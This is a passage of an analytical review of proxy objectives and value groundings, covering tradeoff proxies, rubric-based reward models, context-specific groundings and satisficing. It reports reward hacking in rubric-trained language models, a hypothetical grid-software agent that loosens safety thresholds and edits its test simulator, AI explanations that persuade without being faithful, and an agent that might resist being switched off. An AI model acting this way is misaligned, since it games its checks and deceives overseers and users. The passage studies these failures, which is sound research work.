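A designer could innocently create a tradeoff proxy, which includes every relevant feature but may weight them wrongly. In one of Neth's examples, the true value is a weighted sum of two features, but nobody knows the weights, so the designer adds the features together.

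Cross and colleagues work out how badly such a proxy can do. In this part of their paper, they assume that human value depends on a finite list of attributes and rises whenever any of them rises. The agent's training guarantees that its value function also rises with each attribute, so the two functions can differ only in how they trade one attribute for another. Cross and colleagues also assume that no attribute can grow without limit.

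The result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of possible states where nobody can raise one feature without lowering another. A strong optimiser of a tradeoff proxy always ends up on this frontier, since anywhere else it could still raise some feature without lowering the others. This is a benefit of measuring every feature. For example, a program that scored both equality and total wealth would never finish in a state where it could make everyone richer without reducing equality.

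But the frontier contains many states, and people may like some of them much less than others. Cross and colleagues prove that optimising a tradeoff proxy can reduce the true value to a given level if and only if some point on the frontier has a true value that low. So for any point on the frontier, including the worst, there is a proxy that rises with everything people care about and still leads to that point when optimised. Roughly, this is because any state that is better than this point on one feature must be worse on another. A proxy that gives the shortfall a large weight and the gain a small one will therefore score the point above all the alternatives.

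One example is an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed ingredient budget. It cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. Better ingredients please customers but leave money for fewer meals, so on the frontier, the agent can improve one only by giving up some of the other. At one end, it serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely. Some tradeoff proxy ranks that end highest, even though it gives satisfaction positive value.

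A designer can easily write such a proxy by accident. Suppose the restaurant serves hundreds of meals an evening and customers rate it from 0 to 5. If the designer adds the number of meals to the average rating, six extra meals outweigh the difference between the worst and best possible ratings.

The worst point on the frontier is usually not the worst possible state. A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst possible state only if the set of possible states has an odd shape, which Cross and colleagues call "not terribly natural". They say the same of shapes that rule out any harm. For instance, if every feature could reach its maximum at once, the frontier would be a single point and the weights wouldn't matter.

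#### How large the error has to be

The theorem establishes that harmful tradeoff proxies exist, but not how wrong the weights have to be before harm begins. Neth's example of happiness and beauty, which he uses for a proxy that omits beauty, can help here too, although he doesn't make this calculation himself. The true value is again *x* + *y*, with 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> limited to 20. Suppose the proxy now includes both features but counts happiness *w* times as much as beauty, so that it equals *wx* + *y*. The optimiser keeps trading beauty for happiness until 2<sup>*x*</sup> is *w* times 2<sup>*y*</sup>, unless beauty runs out first. For weights up to 19, the true value of the final state is

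$$x + y = \log_2 \frac{400\,w}{(1+w)^2}$$

The table gives rounded results for several weights.

| Weight on happiness | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Doubling the weight on happiness loses less than 3% of the best possible value. If the world starts with 3 units of each feature, for a total value of 6, optimising this proxy still improves it. With a weight of 4, optimising leaves the world exactly as good as before. With a weight of 10, the world gets worse, and from 19 upwards the proxy has the same effect as leaving beauty out.

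The starting point also matters. If the world starts with 2 units of each feature, worth 4, every weight in the table leads to an improvement.

More generally, suppose the true value and the proxy are both weighted sums of the same features, and no feature can fall below zero. If the proxy's relative weights for any two features are wrong by at most a factor of *r*, the state it ranks highest has at least 1/*r* of the best possible true value. A factor of 2 guarantees at least half of the best value, and the optimiser in the example achieves 97%. There is no such guarantee for a proxy that omits a feature, because giving an important feature zero weight makes its relative weight wrong by an infinite factor.

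This favours the defenders. Measuring everything that matters protects people from the worst failures the critics describe, even if the weight given to each feature is only roughly right. But the guarantee holds only if no feature that matters is left out, and it becomes weak if one of the weights is wrong by a factor of 10.

### What averages conceal

The uHelp alignment score also lets a gain on one property make up for a loss on another, and a longer list of properties gives the optimiser more opportunities to make such trades.

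Suppose a uHelp community has ten properties, each with an importance of 1. One is that volunteers arrive on time, which takes reminders, training and people on standby. Another is that everybody who receives help sends a thank-you message, which the app can do automatically. If the program automates the messages, that property rises from 0 to 1 and adds 0.1 to the score. If it then stops supporting punctuality, that property falls from 0.9 to 0 and takes 0.09 off the score. The score ends up 0.01 higher than it started, even though volunteers now arrive late.

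The limit of 1 on each property only partly prevents this. An efficient program starts with the properties that take the fewest resources to raise. These may not be the ones people care about most, and the program may run out of resources before it reaches the rest.

Adding properties also reduces the influence of those already on the list. If fifty properties are equally important, punctuality could go from perfectly satisfied (1) to as badly violated as possible (−1), and the score would fall by only 0.04. A designer who adds properties therefore has to reconsider the importance of all the others.

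Osman and d'Inverno suggest the average degree of satisfaction as one simple choice and leave others open. A designer could instead use the lowest degree, as Montes and Sierra did in one of their searches, so that high scores on other properties can't make up for a neglected one.

If the program tries to raise the lowest score, one faulty measure can control everything it does, and a longer list is more likely to contain a faulty measure. Suppose the list included uHelp's reversed ratio, which gives its worst scores to people who offer more help than they request. In a generous community, this property would have the lowest score, and the program would focus entirely on making people less generous. Using an average would limit the damage from a single faulty measure.

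### A procedure for choosing and weighting measures

Designers often pick measures by trial and error. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a more systematic, three-step way to make sure that a reward covers what people want, and illustrates it with a car journey.

The designer first lists the objectives of the task and asks why each one matters. Somebody who wants to avoid traffic and roadworks probably wants to save time, so "minimise time" replaces both. The designer then chooses one or more measurable proxies for each of these more fundamental objectives. The length of the trip in seconds stands in for time, a passenger's satisfaction rating for discomfort, and the car's peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly its acceleration changes) for the risk of collisions.

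The second step removes measures that are redundant or expensive. The designer draws a diagram of what causes what, and an algorithm finds the cheapest set of measures that covers all the important ones. A measure counts as covered if it is in the set or if all its direct causes are covered.

In the third step, the designer finds the weights by asking people to choose between hypothetical trips. Each answer rules out some of the remaining combinations of weights, and the algorithm picks questions that rule out as many as possible. The number of questions rises in proportion to the number of terms in the reward, apart from a slowly growing factor.

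This last step addresses the error that makes tradeoff proxies dangerous. In the example of happiness and beauty, somebody who values the two equally would refuse to give up two units of beauty for one of happiness, or two units of happiness for one of beauty. These answers put the relative weight between ½ and 2. From the table, the worst possible result is then about 6.47, close to the best. A few honest answers can remove most of the danger, provided that the true value is a weighted sum and people can understand the questions.

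The first two steps are less reassuring. Shi and Knox assume that some set of measurable variables can capture every fundamental objective. When they can't find such a set for an objective, they suggest redefining it or splitting it into measurable parts. Critics would say this restates the original problem, since redefining the objective may remove the part that nobody can measure.

Individual stand-ins can also fail. A car that brakes hard to avoid a child has a high peak deceleration, so a reward based on this measure would penalise the car for preventing a collision. Leaving out a measure because other measures already cover its causes is risky too. If the diagram misses a cause, the agent may find it and use it to change the outcome without affecting the remaining measures.

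Shi and Knox recommend that when an agent could game the measures, designers choose a varied set, so that gaming all of them would require something close to the behaviour people wanted. For uHelp, a designer might count offers, completed tasks and thanks from recipients. Someone who posts insincere offers would do well only on the first. Two friends who recorded imaginary tasks and thanked each other would do well on all three, so the designer would also need a measure that they couldn't fake.

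Shi and Knox's paper contains algorithms and proofs but no experiments or user studies, so it doesn't show whether people who follow the procedure produce a more complete list than people who don't.

### How much information a safe objective needs

A designer can usually repair a grounding once someone finds the fault. Marklund and colleagues accept this but doubt that repairs can ever catch up with a highly capable agent. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests.

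Most outages in this example are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and changes the simulator so that the code still passes. Both measures look good while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The designer could add rules against changing the thresholds or editing the simulator, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

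They turn this intuition into a lower limit on the information that a safe objective must contain about the designer's true preferences. For each possible outcome, they consider how likely a capable agent would be to succeed if it tried to bring that outcome about, averaged over the environments it might face. Call the highest of these probabilities *p*. If the agent's results are to stay above the safety threshold, then

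$$\text{information in bits} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{q} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-q}\right]$$

Here *V* is the safety threshold, and *q* is slightly above the average result of optimising an objective unrelated to the designer's preferences. The part in brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer, because it takes more information to pick one out. The factor 1/*p* is needed because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the objective has to identify enough of them for the agent to find one it can reach.

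For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and *q* is 0.01, the part in brackets is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. If *p* is one in a quadrillion, the minimum rises to about 290 terabytes. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

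By this standard, adding features to a grounding achieves little. Fifty criteria of 100 characters each contain at most 40,000 bits at eight bits per character, and doubling the list only doubles that maximum. Anything the designers had already taught the agent about human preferences would also count towards the total, so a system trained on a lot of human writing would start with much more.

However, the proof relies on assumptions that a defender of groundings has good reason to reject. One is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help predict how good the others are. Another is that the designer's preferences are unrelated to which outcomes turn out to be possible.

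Under the first assumption, the designer has to supply information about safe outcomes almost one by one. But a feature is useful because it applies to many outcomes at once. If people prefer punctual volunteers, they probably prefer them in nearly every community that uHelp could create, so the designer doesn't have to mention each one. In the example of happiness and beauty, two answers were enough to come close to the best of infinitely many states, because the list of features was complete and everyone knew that value was a weighted sum of them.

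Marklund and colleagues recognise the problem and prove a second version of the theorem, in which outcomes fall into groups that the agent knows about and every outcome in a group has the same reward. The agent can then generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. They argue that this may help very little, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. If the agent can't reach one member of a group, it probably can't reach the others either, so *p* stays as small as before.

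This still excludes the generalisation that groundings depend on, in which a feature means the same thing across very different outcomes. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against listing good and bad outcomes one at a time, but a weaker one against a list of features that people have good reason to think complete. The assumption of independence becomes more plausible when an agent can reach outcomes so strange that the usual features lose their meaning.

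### Language models trained on checklists

Language model training has begun to provide evidence on long lists of measures. Developers first tried combining several learned rewards. Neth cites 2023 work by Coste and colleagues for the idea of using several proxies and ensuring that a system does well on all of them. He notes that all the proxies can still miss the same feature. This approach also requires developers to train and run several reward models.

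A more recent approach uses rubrics, which resemble groundings more closely. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question, and the number of criteria varies by question. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be that the answer advises the patient to seek emergency care. A second language model, called the judge or verifier, checks which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. People can read and correct a rubric, just as they can a property in a value taxonomy.

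In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific rubrics. A cheap judge supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one costing about 20 times as much both graded each model's answers to questions from a different collection.

At first both judges' scores rose, so the model was probably getting better. The stronger judge's scores then fell, as is typical in a Goodhart failure. In the medical test, its score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

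The stronger judge can make mistakes too. Yang and colleagues argue that a judge that was merely too strict or too lenient would shift the whole curve and couldn't make it turn downwards. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a judge whose errors change as the model changes.

#### Misread criteria and missing ones

A rubric can fail because the judge misapplies its criteria or because the criteria themselves are inadequate. Only the second failure bears directly on whether a list of criteria is long enough. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues designed their study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), to separate the two. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific questions, using a weak verifier in some runs and a strong one in others. Three leading models from different companies then graded the answers against the same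 rubrics.

To detect exploitation, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the verifier that all three reference judges rejected. Under the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Two larger models trained with the weak verifier on the medical questions showed the same increase as the small one.

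Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 verifier mistakes. In 36% of them, a criterion required several things and the verifier accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic in place of the precise claim. The strong verifier made about one-seventh as many mistakes, but in almost the same proportions.

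Each feature added to a grounding brings its own measurement problem. For example, "The volunteer arrived on time and did the job properly" sounds like one property but contains two, and a careless checker will give credit for meeting only one of them.

Better verification didn't solve the second problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong verifier, but judges who compared the answers without a rubric preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and the judges without a rubric rated their overall quality lower.

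Much of the gain came from criteria that reward an answer for including something. A model can satisfy many of these by writing more, but each additional claim may be wrong or off topic. Mahmoud and colleagues found that gains on such criteria went together with longer answers and lower ratings, though they describe this evidence as correlational. This fits the critics' theory well. The rubrics listed many things that a good answer contains but omitted some important ways it can fail, and the model's answers became more complete but worse in ways the rubrics didn't cover.

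These two studies don't independently confirm each other. Both come largely from Scale AI, and they share an author, a source of rubrics, and the same cheap judge. The models are also small. Mahmoud and colleagues varied the verifier but not the length of the rubrics, so their results can't show whether longer rubrics would have prevented the decline.

#### Adding criteria and hiding them

The obvious repair is to add criteria that penalise the tricks models have learned. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among these tricks. Yang and colleagues describe a method, RIFL, that adds a fixed set of criteria penalising known failures, and they note that somebody has to write them. A fixed list covers only the failures its writers thought of, and Marklund and colleagues raised the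 same objection to repairing a reward one fault at a time. Other researchers rewrite the rubric during training.

Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% or 50% of the rubric from the reward at each training step and added no new criteria, so the model could never count on any one criterion. They suspected that models exploit general criteria such as "well-organized", which appear in many rubrics and which a model can satisfy by opening every response with a tidy list.

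This reduced the damage but did not prevent it. With half of the criteria missing, the stronger judge's average score for the largest model in the last third of training was 7 points higher in science and 2 points higher in medicine. The same treatment did not improve the smallest model's score in medicine. The model's reward on the full rubric stayed close to its level without the treatment.

The experiment also showed a limit to making lists longer, because several criteria in a rubric often express nearly the same requirement. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, the model can still rely on at least one of them seven times in eight. Yang and colleagues got better results when they grouped similar criteria and removed them together. In an ordinary weighted score, such repetition covers nothing new and multiplies the weight of the repeated requirement,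 whether or not it matters more.

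## Whether groundings tied to a context are safer

In these experiments, each question has its own rubric criteria rather than sharing a single long list. Defenders of groundings recommend something similar for values. They argue that a value has no single observable meaning, so designers should ground it anew in each setting.

One example is gender equality, which Montes and colleagues ground in pay and career advancement at work and in an even division of chores at home. Neither measure can replace the other, because two partners may earn the same salary while one does all the cooking and cleaning. A single grounding for both settings would have to ignore one measure or average the two, and averaging could let equal pay make up for unequal chores.

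*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a research review, describes grounding a value as interpreting it in a given context and representing it through "contextual proxies". On this description, a grounding is still a proxy. The argument for tying it to a context is only that a proxy made for one setting is less likely to go wrong there.

### How a taxonomy changes with its context

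Osman and d'Inverno build contexts into their value taxonomy. A context-based taxonomy has the same nodes and arrows as the general one but its own importances, which don't have to resemble the general ones. If a community needs a missing concept or property, designers add it to the general taxonomy, where other communities can find it. A community that doesn't want a property gives it an importance of zero, which switches it off for that community only.

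In their uHelp example, the single mothers like the even division of tasks that the volunteers supporting older people asked for, and they adopt it alongside balanced give and take. The two communities end up with these importances:

| Property | Single mothers | Volunteers supporting older people |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in proportion to offers of help | 0.8 | 0 |
| Requests in proportion to times chosen to help | 0 | 0 |
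| Tasks spread evenly over volunteers | 0.7 | 0.9 |

A property with zero importance has to be left out of the average rather than counted as zero. Osman and d'Inverno give fairness an importance of 0.9 in the volunteers' community, but including the branch for balanced give and take in the average would have halved that to 0.45. Their worked alignment score also divides by two properties, although the general taxonomy has three.

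Giving each context its own importances makes a large difference to the score. Suppose the older people ask for far more help than they offer, so balanced give and take has a satisfaction of −0.9 when its ratio is the right way up. The volunteers share the work well, so the even spread of tasks has a satisfaction of 0.9. With the single mothers' importances, this community would score (0.8 × (−0.9) + 0.7 × 0.9) / 2 = −0.045. With its own importances, it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A program that chose norms by the mothers' importances would favor norms that stop older people from asking for help, and the context-based taxonomy removes that incentive.

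### Why a narrow setting can make a proxy good enough

The best argument for tying groundings to a context comes from Steiner's discussion of Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. An AI that learns to maximise its score becomes very good at the game, and the score keeps tracking skill even far beyond human level. The score doesn't perfectly match what people want. Bricks at the back earn more points, so the AI tends to hit them first, even if people would rather finish the round quickly. But the AI's inputs and outputs confine it to the game, however long it trains, unless the code has a bug. Steiner concludes that the score works because it is close enough to what people want and the game is too small to contain a perverse solution.

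If he is right, a grounding can omit things that matter and still be safe to maximise, as long as no available option both scores well and does serious harm. A small context is also easier to check. A tester could check every combination of switch positions in Cross and colleagues' railway junction, which has two switches, but could hardly do so for a junction with 20.

A small setting doesn't guarantee safety, though. OpenAI trained an AI to maximize its score in another simple game, the boat race Coast Runners. It learned to drive in a circle collecting the same three power-ups, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. Montes and Sierra's tax society had only 12 adjustable numbers and a fairness grounding written for that society alone, yet the search settled on values that kept innocent agents poor. A designer therefore can't infer from the size of the domain whether a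 perverse solution exists, and has to check. Steiner doesn't expect the success in Breakout to carry over to complicated agents in the real world. Such agents have much more room for perverse solutions, and people find it harder to write down what they want from them.

### Deciding which context applies

Unlike an AI that only plays Breakout, an agent with several groundings has to know which one to use. Unless a person tells it, it has to rely on something it can observe, so the test for the context is also a measurable proxy. For instance, uHelp might classify a community as one that supports older people if most of its members are over 65, or if a few members make most of the requests. The second test would also pick out a community with a few greedy members, which is the case where the single mothers wanted the give-and-take rule to apply.

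A mistake at this step can do more damage than a slightly wrong weight, because it can set a property's importance to zero. If the cut-off were half the members, one person's 65th birthday could reduce the importance of balanced give and take from 0.8 to 0. Osman and d'Inverno's definition takes the context as given. They suggest that a program could learn importances from similar past contexts, but it would then need a measure of similarity.

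Contexts can also change quickly. The 2025 review gives the example of a care robot that may need to act on different values with a patient than with a nurse or a relative, and may have to switch as it moves from one room to the next. Choosing between them would be harder if all three people were in the same room, or if the nurse were the patient's daughter. The two groundings of gender equality overlap in the same way. If a couple run a farm together and one of them does the accounts at home without pay, a program could treat this as work or as a chore, and might reach opposite verdicts depending on which it chose.

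In the position paper *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) point out that many elements of a context change how a value bears on an action. Rules that captured them all would need an exhaustive set of conditions, and a utility function would have to cover every exception and combination. Even ten yes-or-no circumstances allow 1,024 combinations. In one of their examples, someone who normally cycles to work drives in severe weather and plans to make up for it by not driving to a museum at the weekend. A program given only the weather and the journey wouldn't have enough context to judge that choice.

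A defender can reply that people should settle the context themselves. For example, a uHelp community could vote on its importances when it registers, and the app would then need no cut-off. This seems right for an app with a few stable communities, but it is much less practical for a robot that changes context at every door. The 2025 review considers programming all contexts in advance impractical, if not impossible.

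### Moving to a more convenient context

Even if everyone agrees which rules belong to which community, an agent may be able to choose where it acts. Suppose a uHelp member, Marta, belongs to both communities. She often needs lifts and babysitting but never offers help. In the single mothers' community, her requests count against her, so she posts them in the community that supports older people, where balanced give and take has an importance of zero. The app divides the extra tasks evenly among the volunteers, so the only property that counts there is still satisfied.

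If several members do this, the alignment scores could look like this:

| Community | Give and take | Even workload | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single mothers, before | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Single mothers, after | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| Older people, before | Switched off | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Older people, after | Switched off | 0.8 | 0.72 |

One score rises and the other stays the same, but nobody has become more generous. The volunteers have more work, and the older people may have to wait longer for help. Each grounding may still be a reasonable account of fairness within its own community. The problem comes from the freedom to move between them, so checking each community separately wouldn't reveal it.

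Marta has to think of this trick herself, but a program could find it by search. If uHelp let a program decide where to post each request and set it to maximise the total of the two scores, the program could raise that total by sending every greedy member's requests to the older people's community.

The obvious fix is to count a member's requests and offers across all communities. But this applies a single rule to every context again, which brings back the problem that separate groundings were supposed to solve. If Marta also asked for help on behalf of her elderly father, the rule would count his needs against her. The app could make an exception for requests on behalf of older people, but it would then have to check whom each request is really for.

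### Situations that nobody wrote a grounding for

Extremal Goodhart failures show that optimisation can lead to conditions a measure wasn't made for. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) makes the stronger claim that a system's own operation creates contexts that don't fit any fixed encoding of values. He calls this the extended frame problem, after an older puzzle in AI about how a system can determine what an action changes and what it doesn't.

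One of his examples is an AI system trained to be transparent, which at the time means explaining its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. Transparency could now mean a clear explanation or a faithful one. The original grounding doesn't distinguish between the two, because nobody needed the distinction when it was written.

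He makes a similar point about consent. Suppose an assistant must get a user's explicit approval before it does anything important. It becomes part of the user's life and builds trust, partly because trusting users are easier to assist, and that trust makes approval easy to get. The user still approves each action, but might have refused many of them without that relationship.

Something like this could happen in uHelp. Its volunteer community spreads tasks evenly, which made sense when every task took up a person's time. If some volunteers have software fill in forms and order groceries for them, two people with ten tasks each may do very different amounts of work. The members would have to decide whether fairness concerns the number of tasks or the effort involved, because the original property doesn't settle this.

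Spizzirri's examples make it plausible that old groundings will stop fitting new contexts, but they don't show that this happens to every grounding. Breakout is a counterexample to the most general version of his claim, because playing it doesn't change what the score means. He accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a tool that is limited to one task and monitored from outside. Like Steiner, he expects a fixed measure to work where the system has little power to change its surroundings, and becomes more pessimistic as that power grows.

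uHelp falls somewhere between these cases. The app is limited and its members can see how it treats them, but its rules change how they behave.

### Finding out what a value means in a setting

To ground values in a particular context, researchers need to know what people there care about. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides this work into three steps: identifying the values relevant to the context, estimating how each person ranks them, and combining the individual rankings into one for the group. Context affects how people rank values as well as what those values mean. For example, someone who usually puts freedom before safety may reverse the order during a pandemic.

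Liscio and colleagues report that people often give incomplete and hypothetical answers to direct questions about their values that don't match what they do. General lists of human values are too broad for most practical purposes. Workshops and similar participatory methods produce more specific results but usually involve few people. Liscio and some of his colleagues had already developed a method for finding context-specific values in what people write during public debates, but they acknowledge that a small group of experts identified the values and the public took part only passively.

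The 2025 review also suggests that the values behind a choice may differ from those people mention when asked to justify it. It describes a study by Siebert and colleagues, who tried to estimate people's value rankings from a survey. Combining people's choices with the reasons they gave improved the estimates only slightly compared with using the reasons alone.

Some values aren't tied to one context. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), a participatory study of language models in research, participants repeatedly named values specific to research, such as scientific integrity and reliability. They also named sustainability, respect and human care, which they wanted to uphold outside research too. A grounding built only from the research-specific values would leave out others that these users cared about.

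Liscio and colleagues warn that people may also misreport their values to influence the result, and that one false report can change it significantly if the method for combining rankings gives special weight to minorities. In uHelp, Marta could vote to switch off the give-and-take rule everywhere and describe this as concern for older people.

This research is mostly about finding values, with little on what happens when an agent maximises the resulting definition. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite a project that used healthcare user studies to derive functions that score how well actions satisfy the four principles of medical ethics, which Osman and d'Inverno also use. But Tzeng and Dignum note that developers usually check such systems in predefined scenarios with predefined measurements, while real settings are more varied and uncertain. Liscio and colleagues consider even deciding when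 the inferred values are good enough to use an open problem.

### Context-specific criteria under optimisation

No study appears to have given an agent several context-based groundings of a named value and then let the agent influence which one applies. Tests within a single context have had mixed results. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' simulated firefighter did well with a grounding learned for one building, but the search for fair norms in the tax society did not go well.

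Rubrics for language models provide the closest evidence across many contexts. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes much reward hacking to reducing a complex goal to a single number, and concludes that explicit criteria for each case leave an optimiser fewer loopholes. However, the rubric rewards still end up as one number. Yang and colleagues note that earlier work on fixed rubrics for each prompt measured quality only in the domain used for training.

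Separate rubrics didn't prevent the Goodhart failure that Mahmoud and colleagues found in medicine, even with the strong verifier. Judges who worked without the rubrics preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. This probably happened because the rubrics differed in content but had the same gap. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% depended on its being correct or avoiding something undesirable. During training, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. A model could therefore raise its score on almost every question by learning to include more. Writing a new grounding for each context offers little protection if the same method produces them all and leaves out the same kind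 of thing each time.

These results are limited because the judges were language models, which may share blind spots, and because the researchers trained only one model for each combination of settings.

Some ways of gaming a score work regardless of the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that first learned from answers written to satisfy science rubrics and then trained on the rubric score. Increasingly, its answers included claims of meeting the requirements but not the required content. By step 600, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers. When the same judge model regraded the flagged answers with instructions to give no credit for such claims, the overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

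A second model was prepared differently, by writing its own answers and learning from a teacher model's guidance on them. After it was trained on the rubric score, only 1.7% of its answers contained the telltale phrases, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. Both models had a separate set of criteria for every question, so the difference came from how they had learned to answer before that training.

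## Whether aiming for enough is safer than maximising

Besides measuring more features or tying a grounding to its context, a defender of measurable definitions can also keep the same measure and have the agent pursue it less hard. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the optimiser does most of its damage while making the last small gains in happiness, so an agent that stopped at a good score might avoid that damage.

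In the 1950s, the American social scientist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", for accepting any option that reaches a set threshold instead of looking for the highest score. He doubted that people maximise as economists assumed, because they rarely have the time or knowledge to compare every option. For example, somebody selling a house doesn't know what offers will come next month, so she settles on a price she would be happy with and takes the first offer that reaches it.

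Simon was describing how people cope with limited time and knowledge, not proposing a way to make machines safe. In his account, people raise their thresholds when good options are easy to find and lower them when good options are hard to find. This makes sense for someone selling a house, but a fast program finds high scores easily, so a threshold that rose with success would move towards the maximum. To limit optimisation pressure, designers have to stop the threshold from rising just because the program is doing well.

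### Higher thresholds for important values

Montes and colleagues use thresholds to represent how much an agent cares about each value. Suppose the degree of truth of "wealth is equally distributed" is 1 minus the Gini index. An agent that cares deeply about equality might have a threshold of 0.9, so it acts whenever the index is above 0.1. An agent that cares less about equality might have a threshold of 0.4, which lets it ignore any index up to 0.6.

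With a threshold, the agent pursues each goal only "to a satisfactory extent". But Montes and colleagues don't specify how it should choose among options that reach the threshold, and they also want agents to agree on the "best" set of norms. If the agents rank the acceptable norms by score and take the top one, the threshold doesn't limit optimisation.

We can test the proposal on Neth's example, where the true value is happiness plus beauty, the grounding measures only happiness, and the world starts with 3 units of each. The resource limit is again

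$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

Suppose the agent accepts any state with at least 3.5 units of happiness. It can reach this by using spare resources and leaving beauty at 3, which raises the true value from 6 to 6.5. But the threshold doesn't favour this state over one with 3.5 units of happiness and no beauty, which has a true value of only 3.5, less than the 4.25 a maximiser would have produced.

| Happiness required | True value of the best acceptable state | True value of the worst |
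|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.64 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 6.62 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 4.2 | 4.90 | 4.2 |
| 4.25 (the maximum) | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The result depends on how the agent searches. If it changes the world a little at a time and gives nothing up until it has to, it stops at a true value of 6.5. If it picks at random from all acceptable states, with each equally likely, the average true value is about 5.0, and only about one acceptable state in eight is at least as good as the starting state. On average, picking at random is better than maximising but worse than leaving the world alone.

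Above a threshold of 4, the way the agent searches no longer matters much, because every acceptable state is worse than the start. At a threshold of exactly 4, the 4 units of happiness leave room for at most 2 units of beauty, so the best acceptable state is worth 6, the same as the start.

Montes and colleagues set the highest thresholds for the most important values. A high threshold pushes the world close to the maximum of the grounding, where the fewest resources are left for the features it omits. The values that people rank highest therefore get the least protection from mistakes in their groundings. A low threshold on a minor value leaves plenty of resources for everything else, but a mistake there would probably matter less anyway.

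The search for fair norms in Montes and Sierra's tax society came close to aiming for enough. It was set to stop at a score of 0.9, a demanding version of "enough", and it still ended with norms that kept law-abiding agents poor. The search wasn't pure satisficing, since the program favoured high scorers throughout, but it shows that a stopping point near the top offers little safety.

Designers could instead set each threshold according to how far they trust the measure. If they had watched uHelp communities grow and found that more offers meant more help up to about five offers per member a month, they could set the threshold at five, regardless of how important fairness was. They would then need another way to represent importance, such as the order in which the agent works on unmet goals.

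Thresholds work much better when they cover everything that matters. If the agent must reach 3.3 units of both happiness and beauty, every acceptable state is worth at least 6.6, close to the best possible 6.64, and nobody has to decide how to weigh one against the other. But if the designer requires 3.5 of each, no possible state is acceptable. The agent then needs a rule for what to give up, so someone has to weigh happiness against beauty after all.

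### Extreme means to a modest end

Setting a modest threshold also doesn't rule out extreme methods. Suppose uHelp uses a program that must get at least 90% of requests answered. The program could reach 90% either by recruiting more volunteers or by blocking the members whose requests are hardest to meet.

A program that aims to answer 90% of requests could also write a second program that maximises the share answered, and let that one run the app. A maximiser is often simpler to describe than a program that stops at a carefully chosen point, and it would almost certainly reach 90%. The first program's goal doesn't rule out this plan, because the plan meets the threshold.

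Whether aiming for enough is safer depends largely on what the threshold applies to. If the program accepts any plan with an expected result of 90%, it can stop looking once it has one. If it instead maximises the probability that the result reaches 90%, it can always raise that probability a little further by collecting more data, recruiting reserves, or preventing anyone from switching it off. The designers would have to set a threshold for that probability as well.

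A defender of satisficing can answer that a satisficer only might choose an extreme plan, whereas a maximiser has to choose one whenever it scores highest. This difference matters for a program that tries small changes to existing norms first. It offers less reassurance about a capable agent that searches widely, which may find a powerful general-purpose plan early because such a plan works for almost any threshold.

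Jobst Heitzig and other researchers on aspiration-based agents have tried to close this gap by giving an agent a target range for the expected total of each measure, with an upper limit as well as a lower one. If uHelp's target were 88% to 92% of requests answered, handing the app to a maximiser would overshoot it. At each step, the agent calculates which totals it could still reach after each action, then carries a reachable target forward to the next step.

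Many combinations of actions usually meet such a target, so the agent can also follow secondary safety rules, such as preferring plans that change less. In Neth's example, an agent that needed 3.5 units of happiness and otherwise changed as little as possible would leave beauty at 3, for a total of 6.5.

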